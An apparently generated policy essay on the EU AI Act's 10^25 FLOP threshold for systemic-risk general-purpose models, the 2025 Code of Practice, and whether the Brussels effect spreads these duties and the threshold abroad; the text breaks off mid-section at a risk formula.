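# The EU's 10^25 FLOP Line and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: Does a Brussels Effect Spread Them Worldwide?

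## The 10^25 FLOP line, the Code of Practice and the Brussels effect

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 ("the Act"), is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks and go into many different products. The Act places extra duties of testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security on developers of models that may pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

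Most companies that train models of this size are headquartered in the United States or China. The EU can bind them when they sell in Europe, but it is less clear whether its rule also affects what they do elsewhere or what other governments write into their own laws. Lawyers call this influence the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through market forces, without agreement by other states. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 ("the Code") is a voluntary document that accompanies the Act and details how a developer can meet its duties.

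### How to count to 10^25

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or addition. Training a language model means running text through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The total number of arithmetic steps this takes is the model's training compute. The Act's threshold applies to this total, not to the FLOP per second that chip makers quote, which measures speed.

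The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate it. The Commission is the EU's executive and enforces this part of the Act. Its guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. For large language models of the common "dense" type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the estimate is:

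C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four.

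Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the line. The same model would cross the line at about 16.7 trillion tokens and reach 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 20 trillion. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 405B, nearly four times the line.

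The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak that the European Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, then 10^25 operations take 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours. Ten thousand such chips would need 29 days. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its worked examples, the same operations would take about 5.6 million chip-hours.

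The count is cumulative. It includes fine-tuning and the compute a developer spends generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even for samples it later discards. It excludes safety evaluations and failed experiments that yielded only knowledge. It also excludes the compute used to train a "parent" model when a developer uses that model for distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. A small model can therefore gain much of the ability of a very large one and remain under 10^25 FLOP.

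The measurement also allows for error, since the European Commission accepts any method that in the developer's best judgement is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore correspond to a true value of up to 1.17 × 10^25. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It is convenient, though, because developers can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. The Commission also uses a much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

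### What the Act requires

Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, sets out two ways for a model to enter the systemic-risk class. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model above 10^25 operations has them, though its developer can try to rebut the presumption. The second is a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, which the Commission can make even if the model is below the line. The criteria for this decision are listed in Annex XIII. As reproduced on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, they include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the compute, and the kinds of input and output that the model handles.

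Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. In recital 111, part of the explanatory preamble that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, the legislators described the figure as an "initial threshold" that should change over time. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text, which is dated three days after the Official Journal published the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

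Foreign lawmakers who copy the 10^25 FLOP threshold today are adopting a figure that the EU regards as provisional and is under pressure to change. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months, but that the Commission had not committed to a change.

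Article 52, also in the European Commission's text, sets out the procedure. Suppose a Californian developer plans the larger of the two training runs above, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and means to sell the model in Europe. The Commission expects it to estimate the compute before the main training run starts, because companies allocate their chips in advance. Once the developer knows that the model will cross the line, it must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, giving the estimate to two significant figures and the method behind it. If it planned the smaller run instead, it would not have to notify the Commission yet, but it would have to track the total as later fine-tuning added compute.

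When notifying the European Commission, a developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards do not justify an exemption, because in the Commission's view a model with good mitigations still poses the risks they mitigate. Benchmark results can support the argument, and so can a compute figure only slightly above the line. The Commission does not treat high impact capabilities as a fixed level, because "the most advanced models" keep getting better. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a better case for exemption in 2026 than it would have had in 2023.

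A developer gains little by not notifying the Commission, since the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative. If it designates a model under the Annex XIII criteria, the developer must wait at least six months before requesting reassessment and must give new reasons. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

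As for the duties themselves, Article 53, in the European Commission's text, applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever its size. "Provider" is the Act's word for whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give usable information to companies that build the model into their own products;
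- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Models released under a free and open-source licence with public parameters are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless they are in the systemic-risk class.

Article 55 places further duties on providers of models above the line. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the text, which requires them to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level". The remaining duties, summarised in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, are to track and report serious incidents and to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.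 The phrase "at Union level" means that developers must assess risks to the EU, and Article 55 does not require them to give customers in Japan or Brazil the same protection.

Under Article 2, these rules apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Offering the model through an API, a cloud service, a chatbot or a free download counts as placing it on the market. Article 54, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate before placing a model on the EU market.

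The European Commission extends the Act's reach somewhat further. If a developer supplies a model only in the United States, and a customer there builds it into a product for sale in Europe, the developer still counts as the provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", which means giving up that market. The customer then becomes the provider.

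The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, including by fines, began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so for two years the same developer could have to meet the full duties for a new model but not yet for an older one.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires companies to measure and reduce large-scale risk, but it does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The Code is meant to fill that gap. Article 56 provides for such codes, and independent experts drafted this one in a process involving many interested parties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. Two of its three chapters, on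 transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53 and are for all providers. The third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and is only for the few companies with systemic-risk models.

**The 10^25 FLOP line comes from the AI Act, so it also applies to developers that refuse to sign the Code.** Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) and OpenAI has, but both owe the same duties under Article 55 for a model above the line on the EU market. They differ in how they prove compliance. For a signatory, the European Commission will focus on whether the company adheres to the Code, and it may count that adherence in the company's favour when setting a fine. A non-signatory has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's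 own measures with those in the Code, so even a non-signatory may end up using the Code as a benchmark. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

Under the Act, a company is legally presumed to comply only if it follows harmonised standards, the technical norms that are eventually to replace the Code, so signing the Code is not enough to establish compliance. A company can also sign only part of the Code, as xAI did with the Safety and Security chapter, but it must then show by other means that it complies with the obligations covered by the rest.

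The Safety and Security chapter mainly requires the developer to write a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce systemic risks over a model's whole life. Several companies had published similar policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, before the Code existed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the timetable. The developer confirms its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the threshold, and at least two weeks before launch. Within five business days of confirming it, the developer gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It reviews the framework at least once a year.

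The framework describes a cycle of work. The developer lists possible risks and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The developer then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It runs lighter tests at set points during development and must complete a full round before the model reaches the market.

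The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must have defined measurable tiers of risk in advance, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and must add a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. It can go ahead only if the risk is acceptable by those criteria. Otherwise it must add safeguards and test again, restrict the model's use, or withdraw it. But each signatory writes its own criteria and only has to justify them, so two signatories can comply with the same chapter and set different limits on acceptable risk.

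The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the developer sends to the AI Office before release and updates as risks change. Independent evaluators get free access to the model's most capable versions, unless an equally safe model is already available to them. Signatories report serious incidents within deadlines that depend on severity, such as two days when critical infrastructure is affected. They keep their records for at least ten years, but publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only when this helps reduce risk.

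The chapter also covers the company's internal organisation. Under Commitment 8, signatories allocate four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. More than a year after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a guide to Commitment 8, deals mostly with this allocation because it is the part that most needs clarification.

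### Bradford's theory

The standard source for the idea that rules like these spread abroad is *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012), an article by Columbia law professor Anu Bradford that named the phenomenon. Bradford argued that the EU can make its rules take hold in other markets without international institutions or the cooperation of other nations. Columbia Law School's summary of the article, also titled *The Brussels Effect*, distinguishes this from rules that governments agree among themselves and from rules that one government forces on others by sanctions. In Bradford's account, market forces spread the rules, because companies that want European customers adapt to them. Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, a review of the book that grew out of the article, gives an example from her time as a consultant in Brussels, when she regularly travelled to Japan to brief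 manufacturers on new EU legislation.

Bradford argued that EU rules spread only when five conditions are met. First, the market must be large and rich enough that foreign companies will not give it up. Second, the regulator must have the expertise and powers to write and enforce rules. Third, it must choose stringent standards, because a company that already obeys a stricter rule elsewhere has nothing to change. Fourth, the target of the rule must be inelastic, meaning that it cannot move out of reach. Consumers are inelastic because a company that wants to sell to people in France has to follow the rules that apply there, whereas capital can move to another financial centre.

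The remaining condition, non-divisibility, matters most. The other four explain why a company complies in Europe, but not why it would behave the same way in Texas or Singapore, where it could save money by doing less. On Bradford's theory, a company follows the stricter rule everywhere when it cannot split its product or conduct by market, or when splitting costs more than the stricter rule does. The obstacle to splitting may be legal, as with a worldwide merger that a company can hardly complete in some countries and abandon in others. It may also be technical or come from economies of scale.

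Data protection is the most commonly cited example, and Bradford herself gave it in a Global Finance interview, *How the European Union Rules the World*. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in May 2018, Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to its consumer customers worldwide, though it was not required to. That same year, Brazil passed a data protection law that closely follows the European one.

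Trends Group's *The Brussels Effect Revisited* makes the usual distinction between a de facto effect, in which companies adopt the EU standard in order to sell in Europe, and a de jure effect, in which the standard goes on to influence other countries' laws. The de facto effect is more than compliance only if the company also follows the standard outside the EU, as Microsoft did. This can lead to the de jure effect, because a company that already bears the cost of the European rule everywhere has a reason to lobby for the same rule at home, so that local competitors bear it too.

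### Three claims to keep apart

The term "Brussels effect" can refer to at least three claims when applied to AI models, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Legal reach is the claim that EU law binds foreign developers that sell in the EU, and the text of the Act establishes it. When the Californian company notifies the Commission of its 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model and appoints a representative in Dublin, it obeys a law that applies to it, as a foreign carmaker does when it meets European crash standards for the cars it ships to Europe. This compliance is not by itself a Brussels effect. Signing the Code is, by itself, also a case of legal reach, since it gives the company an easier way to satisfy a European regulator.

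The Act's duties spread through a de facto Brussels effect if it leads developers to do outside the EU what it requires of them inside it. This depends on non-divisibility, the difficulty of limiting compliance to one market. A developer usually trains a model once and offers it in many countries, so a dangerous-capability test before release also benefits users in Texas. But a developer can easily confine a report to the AI Office or a delayed launch to Europe. The Act must also cause the conduct. If a developer would have run the same test without the Act, under its own policy that predates the Code, its conduct matches the EU rule but does not result from it.

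The spread of the number is the claim that others adopt 10^25 itself as the trigger for duties. It is the narrowest of the three claims and the easiest to check. The effect would be de facto if developers used the number in their own policies, and de jure if lawmakers elsewhere wrote it into statute. A legislature that regulates by training compute but chooses a different figure may well have taken the idea from Brussels, but it has not made the EU's line a worldwide standard. A developer could also carry out every duty in Article 55 worldwide but choose which models to test by their capabilities, without using the 10^25 threshold.

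## The case that developers carry the EU line worldwide

If Bradford's theory holds for AI, a developer that complies with the Act in Europe will end up doing much the same everywhere, because a second standard would cost it more than it saves. Researchers and policy analysts who expect this have each made parts of the argument. Put together in its strongest form, it runs as follows:

1. A developer of frontier models, the most advanced ones, will not give up the EU market.
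2. It trains each model once and sells that model everywhere.
3. When it tests and secures the model for Europe, it therefore tests and secures it for all its customers.
4. Having paid for this, it gains little from a lower standard elsewhere, and it may support laws that impose the same cost on its rivals.

Conclusion: developers carry out the Act's duties worldwide, without a treaty and without other governments requiring it.

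In TechTarget's *U.S. could feel effects of EU AI Act as companies comply*, Mia Hoffman, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expects the EU's protections to reach American consumers too, because companies will probably release the same models in both markets. She thinks they are unlikely to build separate versions, given what the largest models cost to train.

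A second version costs much more to train for a larger model. A 10^25 FLOP training run takes about 7 million chip-hours, as calculated above. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, repeating it for customers outside Europe would cost about $14 million, which a large company could afford. Repeating a run fifty times as big would cost about $700 million. Hoffman's point is therefore stronger for the largest models than for those just over the line.

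Testing a model for Europe also helps customers elsewhere because they use the same model. Guarding only the European servers would not protect the model, because thieves who copy its parameters from a server in Virginia get the same model that runs in Dublin.

### Why one standard may be cheaper than two

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, give the fullest account of the company's choice. Charlotte Siegmann was then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and Markus Anderljung at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They divide the choice into two decisions. The company first decides whether to stay in the EU under the new rules. If it stays, it decides whether to sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere too or to make a separate version for other markets. It sells the compliant product everywhere if:

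R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

The terms all refer to business outside the EU. R₁ is the revenue from the compliant product, and V₁ is the compliance cost that grows with the number of customers. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for the separate version. F is the fixed cost of making that version comply with other countries' laws, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. The fixed cost of complying with EU law is left out because a company that stays in the EU market pays it either way.

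By this inequality, a developer gains from a separate version only if the lower standard earns or saves it more than F + D. If D is $700 million for a second training run, dropping the EU measures would have to be worth more than that in the rest of the world. In this simplified model, a product that complies with EU law also complies with every other country's law.

The EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) offers a precedent. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, multinationals often found it more efficient to apply one standard based on GDPR than to manage different rules in different countries. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 thesis by Jeremy Colvin, who found that 58% of popular websites offered American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere, so the spread was partial even in this best-known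 case.

### Bradford's five conditions applied to a frontier developer

The EU market must be too valuable for companies to leave. Bradford told Global Finance that "few companies can afford to abandon trading with Europe". According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the absolute size of the EU market determines whether a company stays, while its share of the world market affects whether the company sells the European version elsewhere. They put that share at 15% or more, based on three rough estimates. Europe accounted for about $17 billion of the $85 billion spent on AI worldwide in 2021, or 20%. The Commission assumed 22%, the EU's share of the software market. The EU produced 15% of world GDP. Siegmann and Anderljung's conclusion gives a wider range of 5 to 20%.

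They add a factor that Bradford does not list, the number of competitors. A few large multinationals can more easily settle on the same policy, so that none loses customers to a cheaper rival. When the EU introduced a voluntary code of conduct on illegal hate speech online, Google, Facebook and other large companies applied it worldwide. Frontier AI also has few developers and a voluntary EU code.

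The regulator must be able to write workable rules and punish breaches. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung had doubts about whether the EU could. The first draft of the Act demanded training data "free of errors and complete", which is almost impossible, and the Commission expected each member state to hire only 1 to 25 extra people for enforcement. The EU's capacity to regulate frontier models has since improved. The AI Office supervises developers directly, so enforcement does not depend on 27 national authorities, and the Commission can now impose fines.

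EU rules must also be stricter than those elsewhere, though not in every respect, as Siegmann and Anderljung note. The two expected the United States to regulate AI less strictly than the EU, and federal policy has since moved further in that direction. In Bradford's theory, a laxer American government makes the EU rule more likely to be the binding one. Hoffman similarly argues that Washington's deregulatory agenda "does not prevent U.S. AI companies from having to comply" with EU rules.

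The fourth condition is that the regulation's targets cannot move out of its reach. European consumers meet it because the Act also covers the foreign models they might choose instead. A business could move some work abroad, but Siegmann and Anderljung expect this to be worthwhile only if compliance is very expensive. They also apply the condition to customers outside the EU, who must not abandon the compliant product for a cheaper or less restricted one. This seems easy to satisfy when compliance means testing a model before release, which those customers never notice, and harder when it means adding safeguards that make the model refuse more requests.

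Siegmann and Anderljung refine the last condition, non-divisibility, by asking how early in production a company must "fork" its product into two versions. An early fork, such as using different training data, is expensive because the company must maintain two models. A late fork can be very cheap. Tesla complied with European driver-assistance rules by limiting Autopilot there with a software update, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. An AI developer could similarly add a filter for European users only.

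The case for non-divisibility is therefore strongest for duties that concern the model itself or the whole company, such as testing, risk management and the protection of parameters. Medical devices, which Siegmann and Anderljung discuss as a separate case, offer a partial parallel. Manufacturers tend to sell one version worldwide because much of the development cost goes into safety and efficacy studies, which they might have to repeat if they changed the device. But American regulators also impose strict requirements on devices, so a manufacturer could not avoid the cost by making a separate American version.

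### What the 2022 study predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung assessed the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, which mainly regulated "high-risk" uses of AI and had no 10^25 line or special duties for general-purpose models. They tentatively concluded that parts of it would spread through companies' conduct, most likely for medical devices, software for hiring and managing workers, and some general-purpose models. They expected little effect where markets are regional, as in credit scoring and policing. They expected less effect on Chinese companies, most of which sold mainly at home or already had separate products for foreign markets.

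Their predictions about individual requirements are more relevant to frontier developers, because several of those requirements resemble duties that the Act later placed on systemic-risk models. The table pairs each requirement with the most similar duty.

| Requirement in the 2021 proposal | Why Siegmann and Anderljung expected it to spread | Nearest duty for a systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
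| Risk management | Mostly a fixed cost, and companies commonly have a risk function already | Assessing and mitigating systemic risks |
| Technical documentation | Cheap to share once written, and useful to customers | Documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model |
| Accuracy and robustness | May require changes to the underlying model | Evaluation, including adversarial testing |
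| Cybersecurity | Fixes made for Europe also improve the product elsewhere | Protection of the model and its infrastructure |

The fixed costs can be small for a company of this size. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. Siegmann and Anderljung also suggest that companies may have a legal reason to act outside Europe on what they learn from their European risk procedures. If a company finds a fault through those procedures, an American court could conclude that it had good reason to expect the same fault in the United States. They acknowledge that this could instead lead some companies to separate their products and risk teams so that findings in Europe do not apply elsewhere.

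For general-purpose models, they judged an effect "likely for some", depending on three things: how large the market for high-risk uses became, whether the Act would cover such models, and whether compliance would require early changes, for instance in the first stage of training. Legislators soon settled the question of coverage by amending the proposal to include general-purpose models, as a later summary of the study by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes. The market for high-risk uses now matters less, because Article 55 applies to a systemic-risk model regardless of how customers use it. Whether compliance requires early changes is still an open question, and non-divisibility depends on the answer.

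The forecast thus moderately supports the claim that the duties spread. It was based on theory and earlier EU laws, and a later article that cites it, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, says it was still too soon to test empirically whether the Act had set a worldwide standard.

Siegmann and Anderljung had less evidence for the last step of the argument, in which companies lobby for European rules at home. They found only one clear case involving an EU rule. European companies subject to an EU environmental management and auditing scheme allied with the green movement to promote it, and in 1996 the International Organization for Standardization adopted a similar standard, ISO 14001. The heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft called for an American privacy law after the GDPR took effect, but it is unclear how much lobbying followed. California's rules, such as those on car emissions, have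 spread this way more often. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought EU-like AI rules would most plausibly reach US federal law through the states, with companies that had opposed a state law later asking Congress for a national one.

### The Code as an example for others

Some analysts expect the Code to carry the Act's duties abroad. Moës (2024) made this case in *Why does the GPAI Code of Practice matter to Europe*, published in November 2024, when drafting had only just begun. He noted that most of the influential developers are in the United States or the United Kingdom, neither of which had a comprehensive AI law. He argued that the EU could use the Code to fill this gap because it was the first to legislate and has many consumers. Siegmann and Anderljung thank Moës for comments on their study, so his view is not entirely independent of theirs.

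Moës also expected the Code to turn the Act's duties into specific measures and performance indicators that become part of engineers' daily work in designing a model. A laboratory that works this way for its European launch is unlikely to use a different process for the same model elsewhere. Moës wrote throughout of what the Code "can" do, so his article is better read as a description of the mechanism than as evidence that it has worked.

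In August 2025, a month after the final Code, the London international affairs think tank Chatham House published *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics*. It observed that many companies had protested but signed anyway rather than risk non-compliance or damage to their reputation. It concluded that technology companies may complain about rules from Brussels but will mostly try to comply. These signatures are good evidence of the EU law's reach, but not yet of its duties spreading beyond Europe.

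Chatham House sees the Code's worldwide value more in what others can learn from it than in market pressure. It calls the Code a "playbook" for making decisions about AI democratically, and recommends that the AI Office publish an account of the drafting, including its difficulties with lobbying and overcrowded consultations. The Office would share the lessons with foreign regulators, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and the OECD, which runs a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers. Foreign governments could benefit from these lessons without copying any of the Code's duties. Chatham House describes the extent to which others will emulate the EU on AI as "hotly debated".

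### From the duties to the number

Neither Moës nor Chatham House mentions the 10^25 line, and the argument does not need it. Suppose a developer has trained one model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and another with 8 × 10^24. The Act leads it to test the larger one, which benefits customers everywhere. If it also tests the smaller one because the two perform about equally well, it has extended the EU's duties to a model below the threshold, and the threshold played no part in that decision.

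To reach the number, the argument needs a further premise: **companies and regulators want one shared trigger for these duties, and will choose the EU's because it is already in use.**

The premise is fairly plausible for companies. A developer that sells in Europe has to estimate its training compute anyway, and a single internal rule is simpler than a different one for each country. Suppose another government set its threshold at 10^26. Every model above that figure is also above 10^25, so a developer that wanted one rule based on compute would use the lower number. It would then follow the EU's line worldwide, even in the country with the higher threshold.

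Lawmakers have weaker reasons to converge. Copying the EU's threshold saves them work and spares their companies a second calculation, but a different threshold would not keep a model that complies with EU rules out of their market. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's requirements to inspire other jurisdictions "even if they choose to define the riskiness of systems differently". For frontier models, this means other jurisdictions could adopt the EU's duties without its threshold.

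Legislatures can also copy EU law without companies changing their behavior first. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* makes this point about the GDPR, distinguishing its adoption by foreign legislatures from the market mechanism Bradford described. If the 10^25 line appeared in a foreign statute, that alone would not show that companies had spread it.

The closest support for the premise is a letter, reported by TechTarget, in which OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to align the state's rules for frontier models with the Code to make compliance less burdensome. This fits the prediction that a company already bound by European rules will want the same rules at home. But the reported request concerned the rules in general, not the 10^25 threshold, and a company might seek alignment either to avoid additional duties or to impose its existing ones on rivals.

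## The case that the EU's reach is limited, or that convergence has other causes

Some scholars doubt that the Act will have much effect abroad. They expect companies to comply in Europe but do little more elsewhere, and few governments to copy the law. Others accept that developers and governments are moving towards similar rules for frontier models, but think this would have happened without the EU's market power.

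If the EU's reach is limited, developers should behave differently in Europe than elsewhere. They may behave the same everywhere if convergence has other causes, and then only the history of their conduct can show why.

### Which parts of the Act might travel

In 2022, Alex Engler made an early case for a limited effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He took the main provisions of the draft Act one at a time and asked what a company would do about each outside Europe.

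He found the clearest case for EU rules spreading in AI built into products that already have safety regulators, such as medical devices, cars and industrial machinery. Factories make these in large uniform runs, and a second production line with its own tests is expensive. Even here, he did not expect the EU to write the rules alone. Foreign exporters would lobby over them, and other governments could also influence them because the European standards bodies that write the technical details work closely with their international counterparts.

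For AI used in hiring, education or credit scoring, Engler expected whether EU rules spread to depend on how far the system is part of an international network. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from users everywhere, so the company can hardly comply with EU rules for Europeans alone. But a vendor that builds a separate model for each employer to sort job applications can limit compliance to its European models. It might include a cheap feature such as automatic logging in all its models, and pay for human oversight only in the European ones. Engler also expected websites around the world to tell visitors when they are talking to a chatbot, since a notice costs almost nothing. Phone apps that companies already issue country by country might show the notice only in Europe. He thought the Act's bans would mostly stay in the EU.

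Engler wrote before legislators had settled the rules for general-purpose models, and he did not discuss them. A frontier model partly resembles both of his extremes. Customers everywhere use the same trained model, as they use the same LinkedIn, but the developer can vary the service around it by country, as with a phone app.

### How cheaply a developer can split its compliance

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, describe a sharper version of this objection, based on a difference between AI and data protection. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt their data pipelines, consent systems and storage, and then had no economic reason to run a weaker system for other countries. By contrast, much of the work of complying with AI rules is writing documents about a model, such as risk assessments and disclosures.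 A company can therefore offer the same model in every market with different documents.

The Californian developer of the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model could write a full Model Report for the AI Office and give its American customers a two-page summary, without training a second model. D, the cost of maintaining two products in Siegmann and Anderljung's inequality, would then be the cost of some extra paperwork rather than $700 million.

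This objection has an exception for frontier general-purpose models, where reducing a risk may mean changing the model itself. Even then, EU requirements could shape the model only if developers knew about them early enough in development. Schwab and colleagues also report a 2025 reply by Iradukunda that the Code's safety measures all apply to the model rather than to the systems built on it. On this account, customising the model for each market would cost too much, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

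The reply covers evaluations and security, but not filters or reports to the AI Office, which a developer can confine to Europe. **How far the duties spread therefore depends on how many of them change the model, and how many only change what the developer writes about it.**

Documents written for the EU might still be used elsewhere if other regulators found them useful. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) described a compliance team choosing between a package of documents for Europe alone and one that regulators elsewhere could also read. He wanted the AI Office to prescribe a common summary for evaluations, listing the model version, the evaluators' access, how they elicited the model's capabilities, their statistical tests and the hazards they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation was good enough for its own purposes, without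 commissioning another. If the AI Office accepted reports in any form, each country would design its own template and the same team might prepare five packages.

In February 2026 Christoph thought Europe still lacked much of what this would take. He saw few qualified evaluators, no agreed methodology for them to use, and no system for using incident data to improve the design of tests. Without such work, he warned, the EU's investment could become "an expensive island". He also expected countries with industrial ambitions in AI to prefer their own frameworks, even if they cost more, because running them builds local expertise. If he is right, the spread of documents depends on choices by the AI Office and its foreign counterparts as well as on the size of the European market.

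### Why few governments have copied the Act

Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis surveyed other countries' AI laws in about 2025 and found little imitation of the EU's. Peru had two AI laws that echoed the EU's, but analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. The United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches. South Korea's law of December 2024 used the EU's vocabulary of risk and transparency, but it required no outside audit before launch and capped fines at 30 million won, about €21,000. Norway was incorporating the Act into its own law, but this is weak evidence of a Brussels effect because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and has agreed by treaty to adopt much of the EU's single-market legislation.

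Bologa collected several explanations for the Act's limited reach. Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin blames its complexity. The Act combines product-safety audits, tests for effects on fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute, which creates what he calls a "patchwork effect". Even EU lawyers have trouble interpreting the result, and foreign legislators who want to copy it have more. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* similarly argues that a law on AI must be of good quality before it can serve as a model. Bologa also thinks that the EU moved ahead of international efforts such as the G7's Hiroshima process, and that the cost of audits and documentation before launch deters other governments.

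These explanations fit the Act as a whole better than the 10^25 line. A legislature can copy a one-sentence threshold without the rest of the Act's 113 articles. The audit costs that worry Bologa fall mainly on makers of high-risk systems, many of them small. Companies that can fund a 10^25 FLOP training run can also afford the paperwork. Bologa also accepts that the effect could arrive later. A serious accident could lead politicians to look for a ready-made law, and if a few large companies built everything to EU specifications, the businesses that depend on them would inherit those specifications.

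Schwab and colleagues offer more recent and detailed evidence in an August 2026 working paper. They mapped individual provisions in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and sorted them into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of these areas, so governments share a view of what AI policy should cover. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

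That duty is at the centre of Article 55. So as of July 2026, the EU had had no de jure effect on it in nineteen places where such an effect might have been expected first, because they, like the EU, have to govern models that foreign companies build. The sample leaves out the United States and China, and it cannot show whether developers evaluate their models anyway for customers in the nineteen places.

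### The "Brussels side-effect"

Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the Act could spread and still fail to export the values the EU wants to promote, such as fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The problem begins with the EU's powers. The EU can legislate only where its member states have authorised it to, and they have not given it a general power to legislate on fundamental rights. Its lawmakers therefore based the Act mainly on their power over the single market and borrowed the methods of product-safety law, which treats risk as a quantity:

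risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

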